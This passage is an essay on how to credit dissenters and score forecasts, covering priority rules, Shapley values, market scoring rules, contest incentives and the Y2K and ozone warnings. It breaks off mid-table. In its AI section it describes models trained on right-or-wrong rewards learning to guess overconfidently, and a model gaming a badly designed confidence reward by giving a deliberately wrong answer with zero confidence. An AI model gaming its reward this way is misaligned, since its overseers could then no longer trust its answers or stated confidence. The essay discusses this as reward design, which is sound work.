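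In practice, scientists who are beaten to a discovery still get some of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in which teams had independently worked out the same molecular structure, usually that of a protein. The losing paper received about 44% of the pair's citations. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%. Nobody disputed these discoveries, so the races may understate how much an obscure dissenter loses. Biologists also overestimated the penalty for coming second, expecting 59% fewer citations when the actual figure was 21%. Overestimating it could make them rush or avoid crowded subjects.

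Priority also gives people little reason to check a claim, as Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). If Ruth gets all the credit for suspecting the drug, Sam might not bother with the hospital records. Vale and Hyman's *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* divides priority into disclosing a discovery and validating it. A scorer could reward the two separately, crediting Ruth for disclosing the suspicion and Sam for validating it.

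### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the credit according to how much each person adds. The scorer imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records how much each one increases the group's achievement, and averages over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

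Here v is what a group would achieve on its own. Suppose getting doctors to stop prescribing the drug would save 100 lives a year. Ruth's suspicion and Sam's records save nobody separately, but together they persuade enough doctors to save 60. Tara's review saves the other 40, but only if both Ruth and Sam have already contributed.

| Order of joining | Ruth adds | Sam adds | Tara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
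| Ruth, Sam, Tara | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ruth, Tara, Sam | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sam, Ruth, Tara | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Sam, Tara, Ruth | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tara, Ruth, Sam | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tara, Sam, Ruth | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

If Ruth and Sam could have saved all 100 without Tara, they would get 50 each and she would get nothing. The 97 latecomers get nothing in either case, because they don't change how many lives the group saves.

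The Shapley value can also handle simultaneous discovery. Suppose that Tara isn't involved, that Ruth and Sam's work would save all 100 lives, and that a doctor in another country independently had the same suspicion as Ruth. Sam would get credit for 66.7 lives, and Ruth and the other doctor for 16.7 each. Sam's share rises because nobody could have replaced him. But if the other doctor had copied Ruth, the correct answer would be 50 for Ruth, 50 for Sam and nothing for the copier. The scorer therefore has to know who would have thought of the idea without Ruth, and copiers have a reason to hide where they got it.

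The scorer also has to estimate what every possible group would have achieved. Three contributors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, but 20 can form more than a million. For a historical dispute, nearly all of those estimates would be guesses.

### Paying people to move the probability

A market scoring rule avoids most of this guesswork by paying people for the changes they actually make to a shared probability. *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (2017) describes the principle: once the outcome is known, each expert receives the difference that their prediction made to the public forecast's score, whether positive or negative. The most common version, which Hanson developed, uses logarithms:

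payment = b × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

The constant b sets the size of the payments. With b = 1, the example works out as follows.

| Person | Change | Payment if the drug is harmful | Payment if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% to 20% | 1.39 | −0.17 |
| Sam | 20% to 60% | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Tara | 60% to 90% | 0.41 | −1.39 |
| Each latecomer | none | 0 | 0 |
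| Total | 5% to 90% | 2.89 | −2.25 |

If the drug is harmful, the total is ln(0.90/0.05), or ln 18. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains that the total depends only on the first and last probabilities because each person in effect pays the previous person's score. The sponsor therefore never pays more than ln 20, or about 3.00, however many people take part.

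Ruth gets the most if the claim is true because she spoke when it seemed least likely. But by her own estimate, she had an 80% chance of a small loss. If each person's probability was right when they gave it, Ruth could expect 0.14, Sam 0.38 and Tara 0.23, so Sam contributed the most on that measure.

The table compares the shares of the credit under each rule, given that the drug is harmful.

| Rule | Ruth | Sam | Tara | Each latecomer |
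|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Priority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 43% | 43% | 13% | 0% |
| Market scoring rule | 48% | 38% | 14% | 0% |

The last two rows are similar only because of the numbers in this example. Suppose neither Ruth's evidence nor Sam's changes the probability alone, but together they raise it from 5% to 60%. The market scoring rule gives ln 12, or about 2.48, to whoever speaks second and nothing to whoever speaks first, so both have a reason to wait. The Shapley value would give them 1.24 each.

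Another weakness is that the rule doesn't depend on where a belief came from. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), traders who don't mind risk and consider only the expected payoff from their current trade will move the price to the probability they believe. But if Ruth can't afford to risk much, she may stop at 10%. A richer colleague who overhears her reasons could then move the price to 20% and take half her reward.

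*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that also pays for evidence. Ruth could submit her case notes without betting, and someone with no new evidence could still bet. But payments for evidence are proportional to the market's uncertainty at the time. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty, a market at 5% is 29% as uncertain as one at 50%. Evidence against a confident consensus would then earn less than evidence on an open question, when it should earn more to encourage dissent.

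### Latecomers with better positions

Actual credit may not follow any of these rules. In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, Hanson imagines two researchers, one who devotes a career to an unpopular view and one who sticks to the standard view. The cautious researcher collects better jobs, publications and contacts. When the unpopular view becomes respectable, new funders prefer the cautious researcher, who brings more prestige and can explain the subject to a conventional audience. A few early wins lead to more, and the latecomer's methods and topics become standard, so the latecomer looks like the real innovator and the original dissenter looks lucky.

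If Hanson is right, a lack of supporters is weaker evidence against a view than it seems, because people who want credit do better by ignoring the view and adopting it later, even if they suspect it is true. He points out that if the world rewarded correct contrarians properly, having few supporters would be much stronger evidence against a view.

One of his examples is the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis* that the people who came after Deutsch had done much of the work:

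- Deutsch defined a general model of a quantum computer. His one example of an algorithm compared two bits using one query instead of two, and it worked only half the time.
- Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found the first problem, in a simplified setting, on which a quantum computer would be dramatically faster than an ordinary one.
- Dan Simon set out to prove that the advantage was an illusion, and found strong evidence that it was real.
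- Peter Shor adapted Simon's algorithm to factor large numbers, which would break a widely used form of encryption.

Aaronson thinks that Deutsch and Shor both deserve their fame, and that popular accounts neglect the people in between. Shor commented that Aaronson had left out two important contributors, Richard Jozsa and Gilles Brassard. Hanson replied that he had never said contrarians get no credit, and that the question is whether each person's share matches the value they provide and the risks they take.

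Neither Hanson nor Aaronson has counted how often pioneers lose out, so their exchange doesn't settle how common Hanson's story is. But Aaronson's history is a good argument against rewarding only the first person or only the winning side. Simon began as a sceptic, so a reward for early supporters would have excluded him. A market scoring rule would have paid him for raising the probability, whatever he had first hoped to prove. Pioneers can also be replaceable. Aaronson notes that Richard Feynman and Paul Benioff had come close to Deutsch's model, which would reduce Deutsch's Shapley value.

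### Who wakes a neglected paper

Some dissenters are heard only because a latecomer draws attention to their work. Researchers who study long-ignored papers call the latecomer's paper the "prince." Van Raan traced two clear examples. In 1994 the physicist John McDonald published a theory of dark matter that few people cited until a paper by Burgess and colleagues drew attention to it in 2001. McDonald then cited his own paper several times, and in 2007 he reposted it online with a note that it had been the first detailed analysis of the idea. Citations to the other example, a 1994 paper on flat sheets of silicon, rose much faster after its prince appeared in 2009.

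Most awakenings don't have a single prince. Van Raan found that several papers often cite the neglected one at about the same time, because the subject is already "in the air". *Storyteller* (2022) studied papers that cite both the neglected paper and its prince before the awakening. These papers helped people see the connection, but new work published around the time of the awakening directly caused the surge in citations.

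If a neglected paper and the later paper that drew attention to it would each have had no effect without the other, the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. Hermann's case is different because Bell found the flaw on his own. Her paper had almost no effect, so a scorer who rewards effects would give her almost no credit. A scorer looking for good judgement should rate her very highly, since she saw the flaw in 1935 and most physicists still hadn't noticed it in 1964.

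### Bundles of claims

Dissenters usually make more than one claim. Aaronson complains about people who publish many flaky ideas without data and then demand credit when one turns out to be "even 10% right". If a dissenter makes ten claims and only one proves right, a scorer should record one success and nine failures. Scoring all ten as a single claim would give the dissenter either too much credit or none.

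One claim may also depend on another. Suppose Ruth says there is a 20% chance that the drug damages the heart, and an 80% chance that any damage comes from thickening of the blood. The consensus is 5% for the damage and 30% for that mechanism if there is damage. The trial finds damage but no thickening. Ruth scores ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 on the first claim and ln(0.20/0.70) = −1.25 on the second, for a total of 0.13. If the drug had been harmless, the scorer would have cancelled the second claim.

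Logarithmic rules suit this kind of bundle. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) explains that they are the only market scoring rules under which a bet on one event, conditional on a second event, leaves the second event's probability unchanged. Someone can therefore dispute Ruth's mechanism without changing the market's estimate of the probability that the drug is harmful.

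### Dissenters who share a source

Several dissenters can also look like more evidence than they are. Suppose a drug has a 5% chance of being harmful, and a doctor is three times as likely to report a problem if it is harmful as if it is harmless. Three independent reports multiply the odds of harm by 27, which raises the probability to 59%. If all three doctors got their information from the same patient, the odds only triple, and the probability rises to 14%.

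A market scoring rule penalizes people who count the same evidence twice. If the second doctor mistakenly treats the report as new and raises the probability from 14% to 32%, the expected payment is −0.09. But the doctor may not know it is the same evidence. Hossain and colleagues describe a design by Srinivasan and colleagues that asks people for their reasons instead of their probabilities, because probabilities alone can't show which information people share. A scorer could also ask dissenters to name their sources before they see what others have written.

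### Shared rewards in AI systems

Training a team of AI agents on a single shared reward creates the same problem as rewarding everyone on the winning side equally. If five agents earn 1 point each whenever the team is right, an agent that found a crucial error gets the same reward as one that merely agreed.

Comparing the team's score with and without each agent doesn't always divide credit fairly. If two agents find the same error, removing either one doesn't change the score, so neither gets credit. If the team needs both agents, each gets credit for the whole result. The Shapley value gives each agent half the credit in both cases.

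The Shapley value can reward a dissenter who loses the vote. Suppose three agents vote, with ties broken at random, and two wrong agents outvote one that is right. The team scores 0, so under a shared reward each agent gets 0. The Shapley value gives the dissenter 0.5 and each of the others −0.25, because it averages each agent's effect on the score across smaller groups as well, where the dissenter would have had more influence.

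Unlike historians, developers can run those smaller groups. Testing every possible group drawn from 20 agents would take more than a million runs. A developer could instead sample 100 random orders and add one agent at a time, which would take about 2,000 runs. If each agent's contribution is always 0 or 1, the standard error of each agent's average is at most 0.05, apart from any randomness in the runs themselves.

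As with Chai and colleagues' segments of research, a developer can reward each step of a single answer for how much it raises the chance of success. The developer can estimate that chance after each step by having the model finish the answer many times from that point. If the chance starts at 20% and is 50%, 50% and 90% after three steps, those steps earn 0.3, 0 and 0.4. The second step, which may only have restated the first, earns nothing, like the doctors who joined at 90%.

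## How dissenters game a reward for vindication

Rewarding dissenters when they are proven right also changes what people say. A dissenter can make many improbable claims and wait for one to come true, or word a claim so that almost any result seems to confirm it. AI models trained on right-or-wrong rewards develop a related habit of guessing with great confidence.

### Many long shots

Suppose a foundation pays $100 for each claim that comes true after the consensus gave it a 2% chance, and charges nothing for failures. A claim made without any thought is worth $2 on average. Someone who makes 50 of them can expect $100 and has a 64% chance of at least one success. A researcher who spends the whole year finding one such claim that really has a 30% chance can expect only $30.

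The relative score removes this incentive because it counts failures. If the consensus and the true chance are both 2%, someone who says 60% gains 0.80 when the event happens and loses 0.36 when it doesn't, for an expected loss of about 0.34 per claim. Fifty such claims with one success would lose 16.8 points in total. But the score works only if the scorer records all 50 claims, while audiences usually notice just the success.

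### When a correct call is a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to what they see predict extreme events more often, and so get more of them right.

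Suppose inflation varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true figure plus a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is halfway between the usual level and the clue, since half of the variation in clues is noise. A careful forecaster predicts this halfway figure, while an impulsive one predicts the clue itself. The table counts an outcome or forecast as extreme if it is more than two points above the usual level.

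| Per 1,000 forecasts | Careful | Impulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Extreme forecasts | 2.3 | 79 |
| Extreme forecasts that came true | 1.4 | 14 |

The impulsive forecaster's squared error is twice the careful forecaster's, but he makes ten times as many correct extreme forecasts. If the two types are equally common, someone picked for one correct extreme forecast is impulsive about 91% of the time, and someone picked for two is impulsive about 99% of the time. Repeated vindication is good evidence of sound reasoning when everyone makes the same number of dissenting claims, but here the impulsive forecaster makes 34 times as many. Dividing successes by attempts correctly ranks the careful forecaster higher, with a success rate of 61% compared with 18% for the impulsive one.

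Denrell and Fang ran two laboratory experiments and found results consistent with their model. According to Harvard Business Review's summary of its interview with Denrell (2013), *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, people remembered participants for wild bets that paid off, although those participants were on average the worst predictors. Warwick Business School reports that the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind standing apart from others.

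Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes a study of the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of about 50 economists. The study used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and defined an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by an average of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the other economists.

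One economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, visited a Californian company that couldn't make $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. He decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, although most of his colleagues expected both to weaken. He was right and came first in that year's ranking, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two.

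A reviewer at Daily Speculations objected that three years of old data were too little and that the period might have been chosen selectively. Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between economists' scores for correct extreme forecasts and their average errors, and the reviewer thought their measure of extreme forecasts made such a result almost inevitable. This objection is partly the finding itself, since Denrell and Fang argue that correct extreme forecasts mostly come from people who make many of them. The short period is a more serious problem because all of the economists were forecasting the same few years, so one unusual stretch could have decided who looked foolish. Habitual pessimists might have done much better in a survey that ended in 2009.

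In the interview, Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. It may be true of these economists, but such predictions could still signal competence in a dissenter who makes few claims and shows her evidence.

Some forecasters may make bold predictions because they benefit from doing so. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the Wall Street Journal's panel, and their results fit the idea that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than forecasters at financial institutions. An independent forecaster's business depends on personal reputation, so he or she may gain more from one famous success. But the difference could also arise because people who like going against the crowd are more likely to work for themselves.

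### Judging forecasters only after a disaster

People often wait until an event has happened to ask who saw it coming. This rewards exaggeration, even if they then check every forecaster's record on that event. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes, a forecaster who exaggerates the risk of a disaster has much to gain if it occurs and nothing to lose if it doesn't, because nobody will evaluate the forecast.

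*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem with 10,000 simulated outcomes, which had an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. An ideal forecaster used everything predictable about each outcome. An uninformed forecaster always predicted zero. An "extremist" always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. The table gives their average errors.

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
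|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error was about four times the ideal forecaster's, but the extremist did best on the highest outcomes. When an outcome is unusually high, even the best possible forecast is usually too low, so a forecaster who always predicts high tends to be closer.

People who fail to warn can face severe penalties. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal. A seismologist who had warned of a disaster every month would not have been charged in the first place.

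Judging people who warn about bank failures only on the banks that failed would favour whoever warned about every bank. Lerch and colleagues show that selecting cases by what people forecast avoids this bias. In this example, a scorer should look at every bank that someone said would fail, including the ones that survived. Scorers who care mostly about disasters can use proper scoring rules that give extreme outcomes extra weight, as long as they apply them to every forecast.

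### Prizes for finishing first

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but those who want to come first may do better by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters, one of whom believes an event has an 80% chance and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

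In 2007 Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modelled two forecasters who each care partly about their score and partly about beating the other. They found that such forecasters typically announce more extreme probabilities than they believe. CXO Advisory's digest of the paper adds that more competitive forecasters exaggerate more, and that readers can correct for this by moving the stated probabilities towards 50%. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen had reached a related result in 2006 for winner-take-all contests, where forecasters make forecasts too far from their rivals' because a winner who stands apart is less likely to have to share the prize.

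Real contestants sometimes deliberately choose forecasts for their chance of ranking highly. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to measure the incentive to misreport probabilities. In a five-question tournament, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

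Sempere and Lawsen ran another simulation with ten yes-or-no questions. It included ten skilled, honest forecasters and five equally skilled ones who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, the forecasters who guessed at random on one question were the most likely to reach the top five. The skilled, honest forecasters were the least likely of the four types to do so, behind ten people who had little skill but were sometimes lucky. Giving the prize to the top five would therefore have revealed very little about who was good at forecasting.

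Exaggeration can sometimes help the group. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Averaging dilutes what each person privately knows, and exaggeration can offset this. But an organiser who wants to know which dissenter to trust needs to know what each one actually believes.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

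Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can announce any probability, so some false announcements must do just as well as the true one. Their solution is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. For one question and n forecasters:

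chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

The score is one minus the Brier score. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% estimates that she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 48.5% chance if she reports 100%.

With several independent questions, the organiser holds a separate draw for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be very large. A dissenter who correctly says 30% when the consensus is 10% would win 52% of the draws against an opponent who always repeats the consensus, and would need about 2,500 questions to get two standard errors ahead. Comparing their scores directly would take 84 questions.

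A lottery also doesn't limit what winners say about themselves. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can enter many contests and publicise only their best results, and that they may value a high rank more than the money. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which might require larger cash prizes. But anonymity would take away most dissenters' main reward, which is being known as the person who was right.

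### A scoring rule that favoured early alarms

Even without a prize, a small flaw in a scoring rule can strongly reward exaggeration. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that the company Good Judgment uses to recruit superforecasters, averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this wasn't a proper scoring rule, because a question closes early if the event happens.

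Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within a year. There is a 10% chance of a resignation two weeks from now, and otherwise the minister will stay. A forecaster announces p for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, 0%. If the minister resigns, those two weeks make up the entire score. If not, they are only 2 of 52 weeks. The expected score is:

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

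Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest at p = 74%. Someone who honestly says 10% can expect a score of 0.081, but could expect 0.026 by saying 74% instead.

The problem is worse for rarer and more sudden events. If there is a 1% chance that something happens on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing 88% that day. Scoring warnings about bank failures or wars this way will encourage false alarms, because correct warnings are confirmed quickly and wrong ones are refuted slowly.

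The fix is to divide by the question's planned length, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 whatever happens. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had noticed and reported the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but that the other participants had voted against fixing it. The superforecasters' platform uses a proper rule. The flawed rule sometimes rewards pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%, a technique the Good Judgment Project used when combining forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen think the rule may therefore have inflated the technique's measured benefits, but they guess that the effect was small and doubt that it changed who won.

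A bad rule can affect even honest forecasters. Those who happen to exaggerate rise in the rankings, and others learn from their scores that bolder forecasts do better. Some do notice the incentive. One highly ranked forecaster on a similar site said that an early antitrust suit against a large technology company would earn him a lot of points. If there was no suit, the question would probably stay open for five years, and by then he wouldn't care about his score.

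### Claims that fit any result

A dissenter who words claims vaguely enough doesn't need to make many to be vindicated. Suppose the consensus is that office rents have a 10% chance of falling 20%. One dissenter says, "Office property is heading for a painful correction." Another gives a 40% chance that the city's official index of office rents will be at least 20% lower in December 2028 than in December 2026. The table shows what each could say or score afterwards.

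| What happens | Vague claim | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rents fall 25% by December 2028 | "I told you so." | Right, relative score +0.45 |
| Rents fall 8% | "The correction has begun." | Wrong, −0.15 |
| Rents rise, but two developers go bankrupt | "The pain is already visible." | Wrong, −0.15 |
| Rents rise until 2030, then fall 25% | "I was early." | Wrong, −0.15 |

A vague claim can't be proven wrong, partly because it has no deadline. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 64% chance of happening at least once in 20 years, so a dissenter who warns of it without giving a date will usually be able to claim vindication within that time.

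Stating a probability doesn't help much if the audience interprets it loosely. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) mentions the "40 per cent rule", a well-known trick among economists. A forecaster who gives a recession a 40% chance can claim to have warned everyone if it comes, and to have called it unlikely if it doesn't. The relative score penalizes this. If the consensus and the true chance are both 10%, a forecaster who says 40% loses an average of 0.09 per claim.

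In October 2010 the economist Nouriel Roubini put the chance of a second US recession at 40%. He had become famous for warning in 2006 of the housing crash and the recession that followed. Keohane lists several forecasts that Roubini got wrong after that warning. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year at almost $80. In March 2009 he said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it closed the year above 1,115. Critics can list these mistakes only because Roubini gave numbers and dates. His record would look better if he had said only that markets remained fragile.

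Forecasters also have little reason to mention their own mistakes. Keohane quotes the economist Edgar Fiedler, who jokingly advised them, "If you're ever right, never let 'em forget it."

### Overconfidence in AI models

Developers usually train AI models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the foundation's $100 prize, this reward has no penalty for failure. A lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this gives models an incentive to guess when they are uncertain.

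Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward that also depends on how confident the model says it is:

reward = x − (q − x)²

Here x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, and reporting 100% gives 0.20. For a guess with a 2% chance, reporting 100% gives −0.96. When a model reports the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p², so it still does best by choosing the most probable answer.

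The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the needed paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often couldn't be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, including mathematics and general knowledge. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

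| Version | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on the other questions. On similar questions, it reduced calibration error because the model got more answers right, but a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer and is right 63% of the time still has an error of exactly 0.37. On both sets of questions, this model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The reward that included confidence nearly eliminated the error on similar questions and roughly halved it on the others, with almost no loss of accuracy.

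Other rewards work similarly. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a medical model with a method by Stangel and colleagues in which the model in effect bets on its own answer. A confident right answer gets the largest reward, and the penalty for a wrong answer is smallest if the model reported low confidence.

But models can game a badly designed confidence reward too. Suppose a developer replaces the squared penalty with a logarithmic one, which is also a proper scoring rule. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.07. A model could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0. This trick works whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, so it would mostly affect hard questions. *On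 the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed confidence rewards reduced accuracy mainly on the harder questions in practical datasets. Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by using a penalty that can never exceed the reward for being right.

A calibrated reward makes a model more honest about its confidence, but it doesn't encourage dissent. If the consensus answer has a 90% chance of being right and an unpopular one has 10%, the expected rewards are 0.81 and 0.01. A developer who wants to hear the unpopular answer has to ask for several answers and score the confidence in each.

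### The defences and what they cost

Most of these tactics fail if the scorer fixes deadlines and criteria beforehand, counts every claim and penalizes errors. The foundation could charge $2 per claim, so that empty claims would break even on average. A dissenter with a 10% chance of being right would still make $8 on average after the charge.

Counting every claim is hard because people can also choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even when the forecaster knows that probability exactly. They suggest either requiring everyone to answer every question or treating a missing answer as agreement with the crowd. Someone who dissents only on easy questions would then get no credit for avoiding the rest.

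A dissenter can improve their relative score by making the consensus worse. If the true chance and the consensus are both 10%, and someone uses fake accounts to push the consensus to 40%, their honest forecast of 10% now scores 0.09 on average. Scorers therefore need to know who is behind each forecast.

Penalties for error deter honest long-shot dissent as well as empty dissent. A dissenter who correctly says 10% when the consensus is 2% has an expected relative score of only 0.0064, and would need 225 resolved cases to distinguish skill from luck. She would also score worse than the consensus nine times in ten. Many people in her position would rather say nothing, especially if their colleagues can see the score.

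Requiring precision silences people whose insight isn't precise yet. A form that required a measure, a deadline and a probability would probably have discouraged OpenAI's testers from reporting that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, and the company would have had even less reason to delay the launch. Wegener could not have said when geologists would find a mechanism for continental drift, and the one drift speed he gave was badly wrong.

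FT Alphaville defends imprecise and even mistaken forecasts because their reasoning can be useful. It calls Roubini's 2006 speech impressive for its arguments as well as its conclusion. The analyst Meredith Whitney predicted widespread defaults by American towns and cities, and a strict scorer would record only whether they happened. But the journalist Henry Blodget argued that she had done a service either way, because dozens of analysts had started checking local governments' finances.

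One compromise is to let people report doubts without a probability and leave others to turn them into checkable claims. Sempere and Lawsen suggest separating the people who gather information from those who make forecasts, with the forecasters saying whose information changed their minds. A tester could report that a model felt wrong, and a colleague could predict how often the model would endorse users' mistakes in next week's test. If the organisers also reward the original report, they should wait until a precise claim based on it has been settled. Otherwise people will have a reason to submit as many vague doubts as they can.

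## Dissent that changes the outcome it predicts

A dissenter who makes a single honest, precise and dated claim can still score badly if people believe the warning and prevent the harm, because the warning then looks mistaken. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong in hindsight.

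### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage space by writing years with two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. At first few managers worried. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) cites a 1995 survey of 535 British organisations in which 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. By 1998 the warning had become the consensus, and the dissenters were those who thought most of the repairs were a waste. The world spent an estimated $300–500 billion, and only minor faults occurred on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone then claimed victory.

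Thomas, who had led a large consulting firm's work on the problem, describes what happened when engineers set clocks forward. At a Chrysler plant, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out, and at a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. Some errors were not caught in time and did harm. Software in nine British hospitals miscalculated dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong test results. Some who were at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

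Quiggin replies in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that places that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared also reopened without much trouble. One consultancy had expected 35% of failures to come during 1999, yet nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year. Quiggin concludes that people could have seen by then that it was enough to wait and fix whatever broke, except in a few vital systems.

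But Italy is a poor control group. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide, so people who prepared also protected those who didn't. Thomas adds that better tools cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of code to a few pennies, which helped late starters. He also cites an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 per line in the United States. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have started late too. That might have worked for Australia, but not every country could have waited for others to write the patches.

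*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate's special committee on the problem, calls the estimated $100 billion of American spending justified, but describes it as surprising that there were so few problems abroad. It also reports that tests in late 1999 found a failure rate of 0.001% in chips built into equipment, compared with earlier projections of 2–3%. The warning was therefore probably right about much business software and overstated the chip failure rate by a factor of at least 2,000. It is much harder to say how much of the money was necessary. Quiggin found no serious evaluation of the spending, and most of the people arguing about it had either recommended the repairs or publicly opposed them.

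### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Measurements later confirmed the link, and international agreements largely ended production. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated these gases and production grew by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn more than double in the northern mid-latitudes.

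A scorer who checked only whether the ozone layer had collapsed would mark Molina and Rowland's warning wrong. They still shared a Nobel Prize in 1995, because other scientists could test the chemistry without letting the disaster happen. How much harm they prevented is less certain. The estimates assume that production would have kept growing 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, but governments might have acted later, once the damage was obvious. This assumption affects the estimate for 2065 much more than the one for 2020.

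### Credit for the ignored warner

Suppose a danger is real and would cost 100 if it happened and 10 to prevent. The table shows how a vindication label would treat someone who warned of it and a sceptic who said nothing would happen.

| Did anyone warn? | Did people act? | Total cost | Warner's label | Sceptic's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
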